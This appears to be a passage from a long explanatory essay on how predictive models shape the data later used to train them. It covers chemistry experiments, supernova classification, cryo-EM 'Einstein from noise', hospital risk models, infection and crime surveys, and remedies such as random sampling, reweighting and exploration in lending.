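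The database contains successes but no count of attempts, so it could not show whether the popular amines worked better or chemists had tried them more often. The researchers therefore chose 55 amines that anyone can buy at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 rare in the database or missing from it. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in all, and chose the acidity and the amount of amine at random. The students who ran the reactions and graded the crystals did not know which amines were popular.

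At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the popular amines deserved their popularity. Popularity isn't always misleading, though. Jia and colleagues cite a study of protein crystals in which 36% of published structures used one family of additives, whose true success rate of 59% would have justified using it more.

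Chemists also chose reaction conditions out of habit. In 557 earlier reactions from the laboratory's notebooks, three students had worked almost exclusively at pH 8, following a published precedent. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH, although more often at higher pH. Their conditions still weren't spread evenly, because the researchers drew them from distributions that peaked at the precedent and excluded physically unsuitable values.

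The researchers then trained one set of models on human-chosen reactions and another on random ones, using the same 37 amines for both. They compared the best model of each kind on 110 new reactions with 11 amines that neither model had seen. Forty-one of these reactions succeeded.

| Measure | Trained on human-chosen reactions | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
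| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of the 41 successes predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a working reaction, out of 7 | 5 | 7 |

The model trained on human choices was only slightly more accurate than predicting failure every time, which would have been right for 63% of the reactions. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23, but 16 succeeded.

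The comparison favours random data to some extent, because the conditions of the test reactions were also random. A follow-up with 100 further reactions, each predicted to work by only one of the two models, was less one-sided. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 compared with 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data did so, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. Human-chosen data may therefore be a good guide for some amines, but it led the model to predict failure for many reactions that would have worked.

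### Finding more with fewer trials

The same experiment also shows why researchers want a model's help. Only 37% of the 110 test reactions succeeded. The reported figures imply that a chemist who ran only the reactions recommended by the model trained on random data would have run about half of the 110 reactions, succeeded in about two-thirds of them, and found 35 of the 41 successes.

The model trained on human choices would have looked almost as good in daily use, since about 60% of its recommendations would have succeeded. But it would have steered the chemist away from 22 successful reactions, and a laboratory that followed its recommendations would never have learned about them. A high success rate therefore shows that a model is useful for finding successful reactions, but doesn't measure how many it misses.

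*AI in Science* describes AI in economic terms, as a better way to search huge numbers of combinations, which makes research more productive. The paper predicts that the gains will vary between fields and between stages of the work. It contrasts biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which offers few anomalies to learn from. It also describes human judgement as indispensable for some tasks, particularly where data are sparse.

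Jia and colleagues suggest keeping some randomness in the search. Researchers would list all the options, exclude those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and draw experiments at random from the rest. This produces fewer successes in the short run, as testing recipe D did, but it gives the next model evidence about conditions that chemists usually ignore.

### Supernovae bright enough to classify

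Astronomers' samples are narrow partly for a physical reason. Astronomers identify the type of a supernova, or exploding star, from its spectrum, which shows how much light it emits at each wavelength. A spectrum is harder to obtain than an ordinary brightness measurement, so most supernovae in a large survey never get one. Astronomers train a classifier on those that have spectra and use it to infer the types of the rest from how their brightness changes.

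*Statistical Classification Techniques for Photometric Supernova Typing* (2010) used data from a public classification challenge to study this problem. The training set of about 1,000 supernovae simulated what two telescopes, with four-metre and eight-metre mirrors, could be expected to observe. These supernovae were much brighter on average than those in the full dataset. The paper calls this training set "non-representative" and compares it with about 1,000 supernovae drawn at random from the full dataset after the organisers revealed every supernova's type.

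This is the selective labels problem. Telescope observations determine which supernovae have known types, much as a doctor's decisions determine which patients have known outcomes. Distant supernovae tend to look fainter, so a classifier trained on bright ones has to extrapolate to more distant objects, which may differ in other ways too. Astronomers running a real survey cannot easily make the paper's comparison, because they never learn the types of all the supernovae.

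If astronomers use such a classifier to choose which supernovae get a spectrum, they complete a collection loop. Suppose they want to study one type and take spectra only of objects the classifier confidently assigns to it. They will find some false alarms but hardly ever a supernova of that type that the classifier missed, just as the laboratory never discovers recipe C. *Optimizing spectroscopic follow-up strategies for supernova photometric classification with active learning* (Ishida, Beck and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice of targets as an active-learning problem, in which a spectrum is valued by how much it improves the classifier.

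A better rule for choosing which supernovae to observe can correct only the bias that comes from astronomers' choices. Some supernovae are too faint for any available telescope to take a useful spectrum, so neither random selection nor active learning can add them to the sample with spectra.

### Einstein from noise

Selection can even create a pattern where none exists. A well-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze many copies of a protein and photograph them with an electron beam. The beam must be weak to avoid damaging the protein, so the images are mostly noise. Software selects patches that seem to contain a protein, a step called particle picking, then aligns and averages them to build a three-dimensional structure.

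Particle picking happens after the microscope has recorded the images, so it determines which parts of a fixed record count as data, not what to photograph next. In this respect it resembles the software that ranks existing reports for an intelligence analyst more than the software that tasks a satellite.

In *Quantification of model bias underlying the phenomenon of "Einstein from noise"*, Wang, Yao and colleagues demonstrated the effect of selection with 2 million computer-generated images of pure noise, each 120 pixels square. They ranked the images by their correlation with a photograph of Albert Einstein, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match, then averaged the best ones.

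| Noise images averaged | Correlation with Einstein's face |
|---|---|
| The single best match | 0.039 |
| Best 200 | 0.426 |
| Best 400 | 0.536 |
| Best 800 | 0.650 |

The single best match looks like noise, but a blurred face is visible in the averages. On average, each of the best 800 images has a correlation of only about 0.03 with the photograph. Averaging preserves this small resemblance because all 800 images share it. The rest of each image is random, so averaging shrinks it to about 1/√800 of its original size, or 0.035. The resemblance and the remaining noise are now about equally strong, which gives:

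correlation = 0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.65

Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If researchers average the best *m* of *n* noise images with *p* pixels each, and *m* is a small share of *n*, then:

correlation ≈ √(2γ / (1 + 2γ)), where γ = (m / p) × ln(n / m)

For the best 800 images, γ is 0.43 and the formula gives 0.68, slightly above the simulated value. A more exact version in the paper gives 0.65. The formula does not depend on what the reference picture shows, and the researchers obtained similar results with a chessboard and a leopard cat. The bias grows with the number of noise images to choose from.

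Averaging noise can also produce an image of Einstein without any selection. In the original demonstration, researchers rotated and shifted each of 1,000 noise images to match a template, a picture of Einstein's face, as closely as possible. The average of all 1,000 showed a blurred Einstein. In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) analysed a version in which the software only shifts the images. Any image is a sum of waves, and the positions of these waves, called phases, largely determine where its edges and contours lie. They proved that the phases of the average converge on those of the template, with a squared error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of images. The strengths of the waves need not converge on the template's, so the average resembles the template but does not reproduce it exactly.

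### The HIV protein dispute

This danger was central to a dispute over the protein that HIV uses to attach to human cells. In May 2013, Youdong Mao and colleagues published a structure with a cavity at its centre. Critics questioned whether the images contained any protein. Balanov and colleagues recount that the argument continued through four follow-up papers in the same journal.

That October, three papers by two other groups reported similar structures with three helices and no such cavity, and some scientists called for a retraction, according to Grant's *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) attributes the uncertainty to the protein's small size and instability, which make it hard to image.

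The later structures are strong evidence against the cavity, but they don't show how the error arose. Wang and colleagues cite Mao's paper as a case where image processing failed to reach the true structure because the particles were small. They say the reference model dictated the outcome in such cases. *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) warned that the method's success was spreading it beyond a small community of image-processing experts, which increased the risk of inappropriate processing.

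### Particle picking with templates and neural networks

In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) tested particle picking with standard laboratory software. They generated 1,000 microscope images of pure noise and picked 200,000 patches that matched views of a ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell. Another program sorted and averaged the patches, starting from a random guess, and produced pictures of ribosomes. When they used the enzyme beta-galactosidase as the template instead, they got pictures of that enzyme.

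They also proved that for simple kinds of noise, the reconstructed structure converges on the template, apart from its size and orientation, as the number of patches and the matching threshold increase. If the data contain only noise, a stricter threshold doesn't prevent this, because the patches that pass it look even more like the template. If real proteins are present, a stricter threshold should still help by excluding more of the noise.

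In a more realistic test, each simulated image contained 200 copies of the enzyme beta-galactosidase under heavy noise. The software picked about 350 patches per image, so at least 150 were false. With the correct template, the final structure had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one. With a ribosome as the template, the correlation fell to 0.59 and the structure was a hybrid of the two molecules. A biologist would probably notice this error because a ribosome looks so unlike the enzyme. The researchers think a wrong template is more dangerous when it resembles the real protein, because the error is harder to spot.

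Neural networks have this problem too. The researchers retrained Topaz, a widely used network, on simulated images of ribosomes, then had it pick particles from images that contained only beta-galactosidase. The final structure had clear ribosome-like features and a correlation of 0.08 with the true structure, compared with 0.24 when they trained the network on beta-galactosidase. The standard version of Topaz also picked similar patterns from two separate sets of pure noise, so the two resulting structures agreed. Agreement between independent halves of the data, a standard check in the field, can therefore come from a shared bias in picking.

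All of these images were simulated with deliberately heavy noise, so the experiments don't measure how many published structures are wrong, but they show how a feedback loop could form inside an archive. If a laboratory trains its next network on the patches that an earlier one selected, the new network learns what a particle looks like from those selections, including any noise that the earlier network mistook for particles.

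### Research topics across the sciences

A narrow search in one laboratory matters less if others search elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether research that uses AI collectively covers a narrower range of topics. The study analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. When experts checked a sample, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

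To measure breadth, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. For a batch of papers, they calculated the average position and the distance from there to the farthest paper. They call this distance the knowledge extent:

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

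Here, pᵢ is the position of one paper and c is the average position. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine the knowledge extent of a whole batch, so a second measure is useful. It depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics, and AI papers were more concentrated by this measure too.

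Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as many groups working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. Citations were also more concentrated in AI research than in other research. On a scale where 0 means that every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 means that one paper gets them all, AI research scored 0.754 and other research 0.690.

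Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Part of the gap may exist because the scientists who choose AI already differ from the others, although it remained among scientists with similar early careers.

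The abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but the measurement compares AI papers with other papers, not science with and without AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so those papers cannot have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. Part of the difference may also come from wording, because AI papers tend to mention the same methods in their abstracts. This could place them closer together even if their questions are equally varied.

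The most likely reason for the concentration is the supply of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, but was higher where data were abundant. This could start a collection loop if AI work in those areas produces more data and attracts still more AI research. The study measured papers rather than data collection, so it did not test whether AI work produces more data. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect and that they missed AI use not mentioned in a title or abstract. Most of their evidence concerns older machine-learning methods. Their early results for generative AI are similar, but they call them preliminary.

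### When software runs the experiments

Some laboratories have also begun to automate the choice of experiments. Hao and colleagues note that autonomous systems driven by ChatGPT have helped some chemists and materials scientists run more "adaptive high-throughput experiments", in which earlier results help determine the next tests. They did not examine which experiments these systems choose or whether the choices become narrower over time.

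In such a system, no person with an independent view reviews the prediction before the test, so the weight *w* in the earlier formula for how far people follow a model's advice is 1. The selection rule then matters even more. A robot that follows the greedy rule could test recipe A a thousand times in a week, and those tests would provide no more information about C than a chemist's single test of A.

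Automation could also make exploration easier. A robot would favor pH 8 only if its model or instructions led it to, and it can record every failure, which chemists often leave unpublished. Researchers could program it to use a fixed share of its experiments for the random draws that Jia and colleagues recommend. If the robot chose evenly among the four recipes in 5% of a thousand tests, it would test C about 12 times. In the simplified example, a single test is enough to correct the prediction.

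Hao and colleagues want future AI systems to help scientists gather new kinds of data from places they could not reach before, instead of mainly helping them analyze existing data better. That would require funders and journals to reward work on topics where AI has little data to learn from and quick results are less likely.

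## Why accuracy checks miss the loop and what reveals it

A laboratory that tests only the recipes its model recommends can see every prediction confirmed and still miss the best recipe. The standard check on a model's accuracy has the same weakness. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the held-out outcomes. This shows whether the model has just memorised its training data. But the held-out data come from the same visits, tests and patrols as the training data, so they have the same gaps.

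### A test set with the same gaps

Of the 1,000 hospital patients with identical records, doctors tested 200 and found 60 to be ill. If developers train a model on 150 of the tested patients and hold out the other 50, the model predicts a risk of about 30%, and about 30% of the 50 turn out to be ill. The prediction passes the accuracy check, although only 10% of the 1,000 patients have the disease. Splitting the 200 tested patients differently wouldn't help. Fybish and Susnjak's definition of the machine learning model loop includes validation data, another name for held-out data.

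Lenders can measure the gap if they have repayment data on a representative group of applicants, including people they would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) used such a group to check a credit-scoring model. Testing the model only on accepted applicants gave a distorted picture of its performance, and training it only on them made it worse on all four measures in the study.

A test can also overstate a model's accuracy by including cases that people have already solved. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used hospital records system, is meant to warn of sepsis early. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined its scores for hospital stays that included 3,766 cases of sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When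 they excluded predictions made after clinicians had already recognised the illness, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing.

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture or start antibiotics, and the model's score can then rise because of the doctor's suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) makes this point, and is one of the few studies to measure software that hospitals use. It exposes a flaw in ordinary testing, but doesn't measure whether the model's alerts changed the data collected later.

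### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Researchers have studied that second question mostly by simulation. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of about 31,000 intensive care patients, roughly 10% of whom died. They assumed that doctors who trust a false prediction of death switch to palliative care, so the patient dies and that death enters the next model's training data.

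Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. That is a false positive rate of 20%, the starting point in the study's main experiments. If doctors always trust the model, those 180 patients die too.

| Measure | Everyone gets full treatment | Doctors act on the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
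| Share of flagged patients who die | 28% | 100% |
| Share of deaths the model had flagged | 70% | 89% |
| Share of survivors the model had flagged | 20% | 0% |

The model appears to raise no false alarms in the new records, and testing it on a held-out share of them would only confirm this apparent success.

Adam and colleagues could see the damage because they kept a test set with the original outcomes, which a real hospital would not have. As they updated the model, its false positive rate on that test set kept rising while its AUC hardly changed. AUC measures only how the model ranks patients, and feedback raised many patients' scores without changing their ranking much. As a result, more patients who would have survived crossed the threshold for a flag.

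The simulation also complicates the usual advice to keep models up to date. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but with feedback it did worse. Refitting on the latest year's data alone, which earlier research had recommended for this hospital's records, was among the worst methods. Keeping all the old data slowed the damage because the oldest records predated the model. But in Hardt's analysis, old data slowed the correction of errors, so its value depends on whether it is cleaner than the new data.

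The effect was also weaker when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues call their scenario a worst case because in it, every false alarm that a doctor trusts is fatal.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated a wider range of conditions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model to detect 90% of the events it was built to predict, then measured its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it did not flag.

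| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a model that predicts death after using it | Model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| Hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a new one to predict death | New model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a model with 70% specificity produces 270 false alarms. Losing 9% to 39% of that specificity would increase the number to between 327 and 516. The second scenario is the most awkward for a hospital, because a new model can be damaged by another model that its developers may not know about. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports their recommendation that health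 systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

Retraining can still be the right choice when nobody has acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* simulated a hospital's use of a model on six years of emergency department data, so the model's predictions could not have changed those patients' care. Without retraining, the model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893.

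### Successful treatment that hides a risk

A model that works as intended can also distort the data used to train its replacement. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that makes an emergency hospital admission more likely. A risk score reflects this, so doctors take patients off the drug. A new model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

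Suppose the yearly risk of emergency admission is 30% for patients on the drug and 10% for similar patients who aren't. The hospital scores 300 patients taking the drug, and doctors then take 200 of them off it. About 20 of those 200 and 30 of the other 100 have an emergency admission. A new model trained on these outcomes predicts a 17% risk for patients who were on the drug when scored, which matches held-out data from the same year. If doctors switch to the new model and intervene only above 20%, the next 300 patients all stay on the drug and about 90 have an emergency admission. The model trained on those outcomes predicts 30% again, so doctors go back to taking patients off the drug.

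Liley and colleagues proved that predictions can swing between two values even if doctors respond gradually instead of at a cutoff. This happens if, near the prediction that would come true once doctors acted on it, an extra point of predicted risk prompts enough additional care to cut the actual risk by at least a point. With a weaker response, the predictions may settle, but not necessarily where patients do best. They also construct a case where a better method of fitting the model leads to worse measured performance, so a hospital could reject the better method.

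Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions over the next year. General practitioners have had access to its third version since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built the fourth version using records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the third version's scores (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland*, 2024).

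The new version was more accurate on held-out records. The 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the old version's top 50,000. But those records came from the same years as the training data, so they could not show whether some patients looked less at risk because doctors had prevented their admissions. The researchers suggested giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which guards against underestimates but is slightly less accurate. They argued that the danger existed but did not measure how much the old scores had changed admissions.

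A hospital could also abandon a model because it works, as in the earlier example of the preventive heart drug. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that models paired with the most effective treatments may appear the least accurate.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how large this illusion could be. When a model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity (the share of events it flagged) was about 40% too low and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low, even though its underlying accuracy had not changed.

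The correction estimates how many events treatment prevented and adds them back. If 100 patients get an alert, 20 have the event, and treatment prevents it in another 30, then 50 of the alerts were right, not 20. This requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on the hospital having recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The hospital cannot fully test whether it has. Patients without an alert need no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

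*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that average performance is not necessarily the best thing to monitor. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest also recording how often clinicians follow the model, because if they usually do, its apparent errors could be a sign of success.

### Finds per unit of effort

The simplest check for a collection loop is to divide the number of finds by the effort spent searching. This requires logging every search, including those that found nothing, and noting whether the model prompted it.

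Suppose inspectors make 900 visits because of a forecast and find 108 violations, then make 100 routine visits and find 11. The forecast has barely improved on routine inspection, since the rates are 12% and 11%, but it can seem vindicated because more than 90% of the violations come from places the model picked. The comparison is less reliable when there are fewer routine visits. With only 100, the true rate for routine visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

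As the tanker trucks and the two districts showed, this check misses changes in how carefully people search and gives no rate for a place nobody visits.

### Comparison with a steady baseline

Another check, applied earlier to the invented depot figures, is to look only at places where coverage has stayed the same. This requires a long record of regular observation, which US analysts lacked for some of the Iraqi depots. It can also miss a real change, because steady traffic at familiar depots doesn't rule out new activity at a depot nobody used to watch.

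When a model's predictions change outcomes, the baseline has to be people the model did not affect. Liley and colleagues (2020) propose a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Choosing these patients at random makes the comparison similar to a clinical trial, but those chosen lose any benefit the score would have brought. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding predictions becomes harder to justify once they are part of standard care.

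Untreated patients in ordinary records are not a substitute for a randomised control group. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) points out that hospitals often give preventive care to everyone above a fixed risk score, so the untreated group contains none of the patients at highest risk. A randomised trial avoids this because its control group represents all the patients in the study. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals, though such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

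Hospitals that cannot run a trial could compare patients just above a treatment threshold with those just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends this method to models that change while in use. A patient with a 12% risk might get treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. The method requires the scores, the thresholds and the later outcomes, and it fails if staff can adjust a patient's details to push the score over the threshold. It also reveals little about patients far from any threshold.

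A model's own history provides clues that are easier to obtain. Successive forecasts can show how strong the feedback is, as in Hardt's two-round calculation. Adam and colleagues propose testing whether the model flags a larger share of recorded events after it enters use, as in the example above, where the share rose from 70% to 89%. A change in the patients could have the same effect, so these clues are a reason to investigate but don't prove that there is a loop.

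### Outcomes recorded without a search

Deaths are usually recorded whether or not anyone suspected a disease, so they can reveal cases that selective testing missed, as they helped to do in the heart-attack study. This check requires linking each person's earlier record to later events, including those at other hospitals.

A count of deaths misses harm that rarely kills, and it can't show when a prediction caused the death it predicted. In the intensive care example, a death register would record all 280 deaths but not show that 180 of those patients could have lived. Even complete records can't show when a prediction led doctors to prevent the outcome it predicted. Scotland's databases record emergency admissions whatever a patient's score, but not the admissions that doctors prevented.

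### Random infection surveys and reported cases

A random survey goes further by choosing people regardless of suspicion. The UK's Office for National Statistics began one for COVID-19 in England in April 2020. It invited randomly chosen private households to take part and tested people whether or not they had symptoms. Reported cases, by contrast, depended on who sought a test and whether one was available.

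The two measures diverged sharply in 2022. The survey estimated that about 1 in 15 people in England were infected at the end of December 2021 and about 1 in 17 in mid-July 2022. Between those dates, reported cases in England fell from well over 100,000 a day to fewer than 30,000, and free testing ended for most people on 1 April. Reduced testing doesn't explain the whole gap, because reported cases count new infections while the survey counted everyone currently infected, and infections had been rising especially fast in December. But anyone relying on reported cases alone would have thought far fewer people were infected in July than in December.

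Dividing positive results by the number of tests might not have solved the problem. The table shows an invented town of 100,000 people where infections stay level while a clinic relaxes its rules on who can get tested.

| Measure | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tests at the clinic | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reported cases | 200 | 400 |
| Share of clinic tests that are positive | 20% | 10% |
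| Positive results in a random survey of 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Survey's estimate of the infection rate | 2% | 2% |

The outbreak appears to have doubled if measured by reported cases, but halved if measured by the rate per test. The extra tests went to people with milder symptoms or none, so the number of tests and the mix of people tested changed together. The survey shows no change. Sampling error would normally leave its estimate between about 1.6% and 2.4%, a range narrow enough to rule out either a doubling or a halving.

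This precision disappears for small areas. If the survey covers 20 neighbourhoods equally, each has 250 participants and about five positive results, too few to compare one neighbourhood with another. People who decline to take part may also differ from those who agree, and the national survey left out care homes and hospitals. Even a perfect survey measures only how many people are infected, not how many would have been infected if forecasts had not changed people's behaviour.

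### Victim surveys and police records

Crime surveys apply the same idea by asking a random sample of people what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In 2014, inspectors found that police in England and Wales were failing to record about one in five reported crimes. Forces then tightened their procedures. Recorded violence rose sharply over the next few years, but the national crime survey showed no comparable rise. A model trained on the police figures could have predicted more violence simply because record-keeping had improved.

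The survey cannot replace police records for every purpose. It misses murders, because the victims cannot be interviewed, and it is unreliable for offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession. National samples are also usually too small to check a forecast for a few streets, so they are more useful for showing that a record is skewed than for correcting a patrol map.

The table matches each check to the distortion it is best at detecting.

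| Check | Distortion it can detect |
|---|---|
| Finds per unit of effort | More searching that looks like more activity |
| Places with steady coverage | New coverage that looks like a rise or a spread |
| Randomly chosen people whom the model does not affect | Outcomes that the predictions changed |
| Deaths and other outcomes recorded for everyone | Serious cases missed because nobody tested for them |
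| Random survey | A skewed choice of whom to test or which crimes to record |
| Successive forecasts from retrained models | Predictions that feed back into their own training data |

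## Random sampling and reweighting

When national surveys are too coarse to correct a record, an organisation can gather its own representative sample by choosing some of its checks at random. If it also records how likely each check was to be made, it can correct the data from its targeted checks too.

### Weighting by the chance of a visit

Inspectors can visit two sites on any of 1,000 days, and each site has a violation on 100 of those days. A daily lottery gives the first site a 90% chance of a visit and the second a 10% chance. On average, the inspectors find 90 violations at the first site and 10 at the second, so the raw record makes the first look nine times as bad. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing the finds by the chance of a visit:

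weighted finds = finds / chance of a visit

| Site | Days visited | Finds | Weight of each find | Weighted finds | Range in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 90 | 1.11 | 100 | 93 to 107 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 to 160 |

The weighted totals are equal on average, but the second site's is much less certain. The number of finds at either site typically varies by about 3 by chance, and weighting multiplies that error by 1.1 at the first site and by 10 at the second. If the inspectors went to the second site on only 1% of days, each find would count as 100, and there would be a 37% chance that they found nothing and estimated zero violations. If they never went there, weighting could not correct the total, because there would be no finds to multiply.

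Developers can use the same weights in training. Each visit to the second site, including visits that find nothing, then counts nine times as much as a visit to the first. The method comes from survey design, and Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952. The urn repair by Ensign and colleagues has the same effect, which it achieves by discarding finds.

With the lottery, the analyst knows the chances of inspection. If inspectors follow hunches instead, the analyst has to estimate those chances, and the hunches can distort the weights just as doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing did.

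### What empty checks reveal

Random checks are informative even when they find nothing. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* checks in a row are empty is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, 300 checks are all empty with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors who find nothing in 300 random checks can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The general version is the rule of three:

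upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / number of empty checks

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 5%, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty checks that find nothing give an upper bound of about 10% on the rate, and 3,000 give an upper bound of about 0.1%.

The rule assumes that a check always reveals what is there. If analysts would recognise a camouflaged launcher in only one out of five images that contain one, then seeing none in 300 random images means the rate is below about 5%, not 1%. The rule also fails if a model picked the 300 images, since they may differ from the rest.

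### Giving up finds to learn

A random check usually finds less than a check targeted at the most likely place. If targeted visits find a violation 20% of the time and random visits 5%, an inspectorate that makes 100 of its 1,000 yearly visits at random will find about 185 violations instead of 200. But it also gets a small but representative sample every year, which can expose errors in the current model and help train the next one.

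Choosing a fixed share of inspections at random is easy to run and explain, and it lets inspectors keep checking for change. But these inspections are as likely to go to a place the inspectors already understand as to one they know nothing about.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores mainly where the evidence is thin. The software keeps a range of plausible rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Say that 100 visits to district A have found 10 violations, while no visit to district B has found any. If every rate seemed equally plausible before the first visit, the software would send the next inspector to B with these probabilities:

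| Visits to B so far, all empty | Chance that the next visit goes to B |
|---|---|
| 5 | 51% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.04% |

After five empty visits, B could easily be worse than A, but after 100 it almost certainly isn't, so the software stops sending inspectors there. This leads to more finds as long as the districts stay the same. If B later became the worst district in the city, inspectors would make about 2,700 visits elsewhere, on average, before going back. Software can limit this risk by discarding old results, which widens the range for B again.

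### Lending to learn who repays

Exploration leads to greater losses when checking the model requires a risky decision. A bank, for example, may have to lose money on loans to discover that its model is wrong.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a bank that sees credit scores between 300 and 820 and makes a profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank lent to everyone above a starting score, trained a model on the repayments and used it to set a new lending rule. If the starting score was 650 or higher, the new rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank had. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly the best possible rule.

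A lenient start doesn't remove the problem, because any hard cutoff leaves some applicants with no chance of a loan. The researchers also proved that a bank that starts out too strict can keep refusing the same good applicants forever. This happens if its learning method changes the rule only after a wrong prediction and its model is right about every accepted borrower.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. With inverse-probability weights, the bank can in principle use data from such a policy to get as close as it likes to the best lending rule. The policy doesn't strictly have to be random, since the bank could accept every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a version that always lends to applicants the model predicts will repay and randomizes only among the others.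 Refusing a promising applicant at random would lose the bank a good loan and provide no data about repayment.

Dennis Wei of IBM Research objects that this approach leaves out the cost of exploring. For example, a bank might gain $200 on each loan that is repaid and lose $800 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. In a new group of applicants, the rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The bank would lose an average of $50 on the next loan, so it would refuse if it considered only that loan. Lending to 100 members of the group would cost $5,000 on average but almost certainly reveal the true rate. If the rate is 90%, each later loan earns an average of $100. Since there is an even chance of that, the expected profit from 1,000 later applicants is $50,000, but from only 50 it is $2,500, which is less than the cost of the first 100 loans.

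Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best lending policy for a single group with an unknown repayment rate. If the bank values future profits less than present ones, the best policy is to accept everyone while the group's estimated repayment rate stays above a threshold and no one once it falls below, so there is no lottery. The threshold starts low and rises towards the break-even rate as evidence builds up. Once the bank stops lending, it never learns more about the group.

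A creditworthy group with a few unlucky early borrowers could therefore lose access to loans for good. The policy allows this risk because more exploration would cost the bank more than it expects to gain. Wei proved that if future profits count as much as present ones, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance. So how much an organisation should guard against self-confirming data depends partly on how much it values the distant future.

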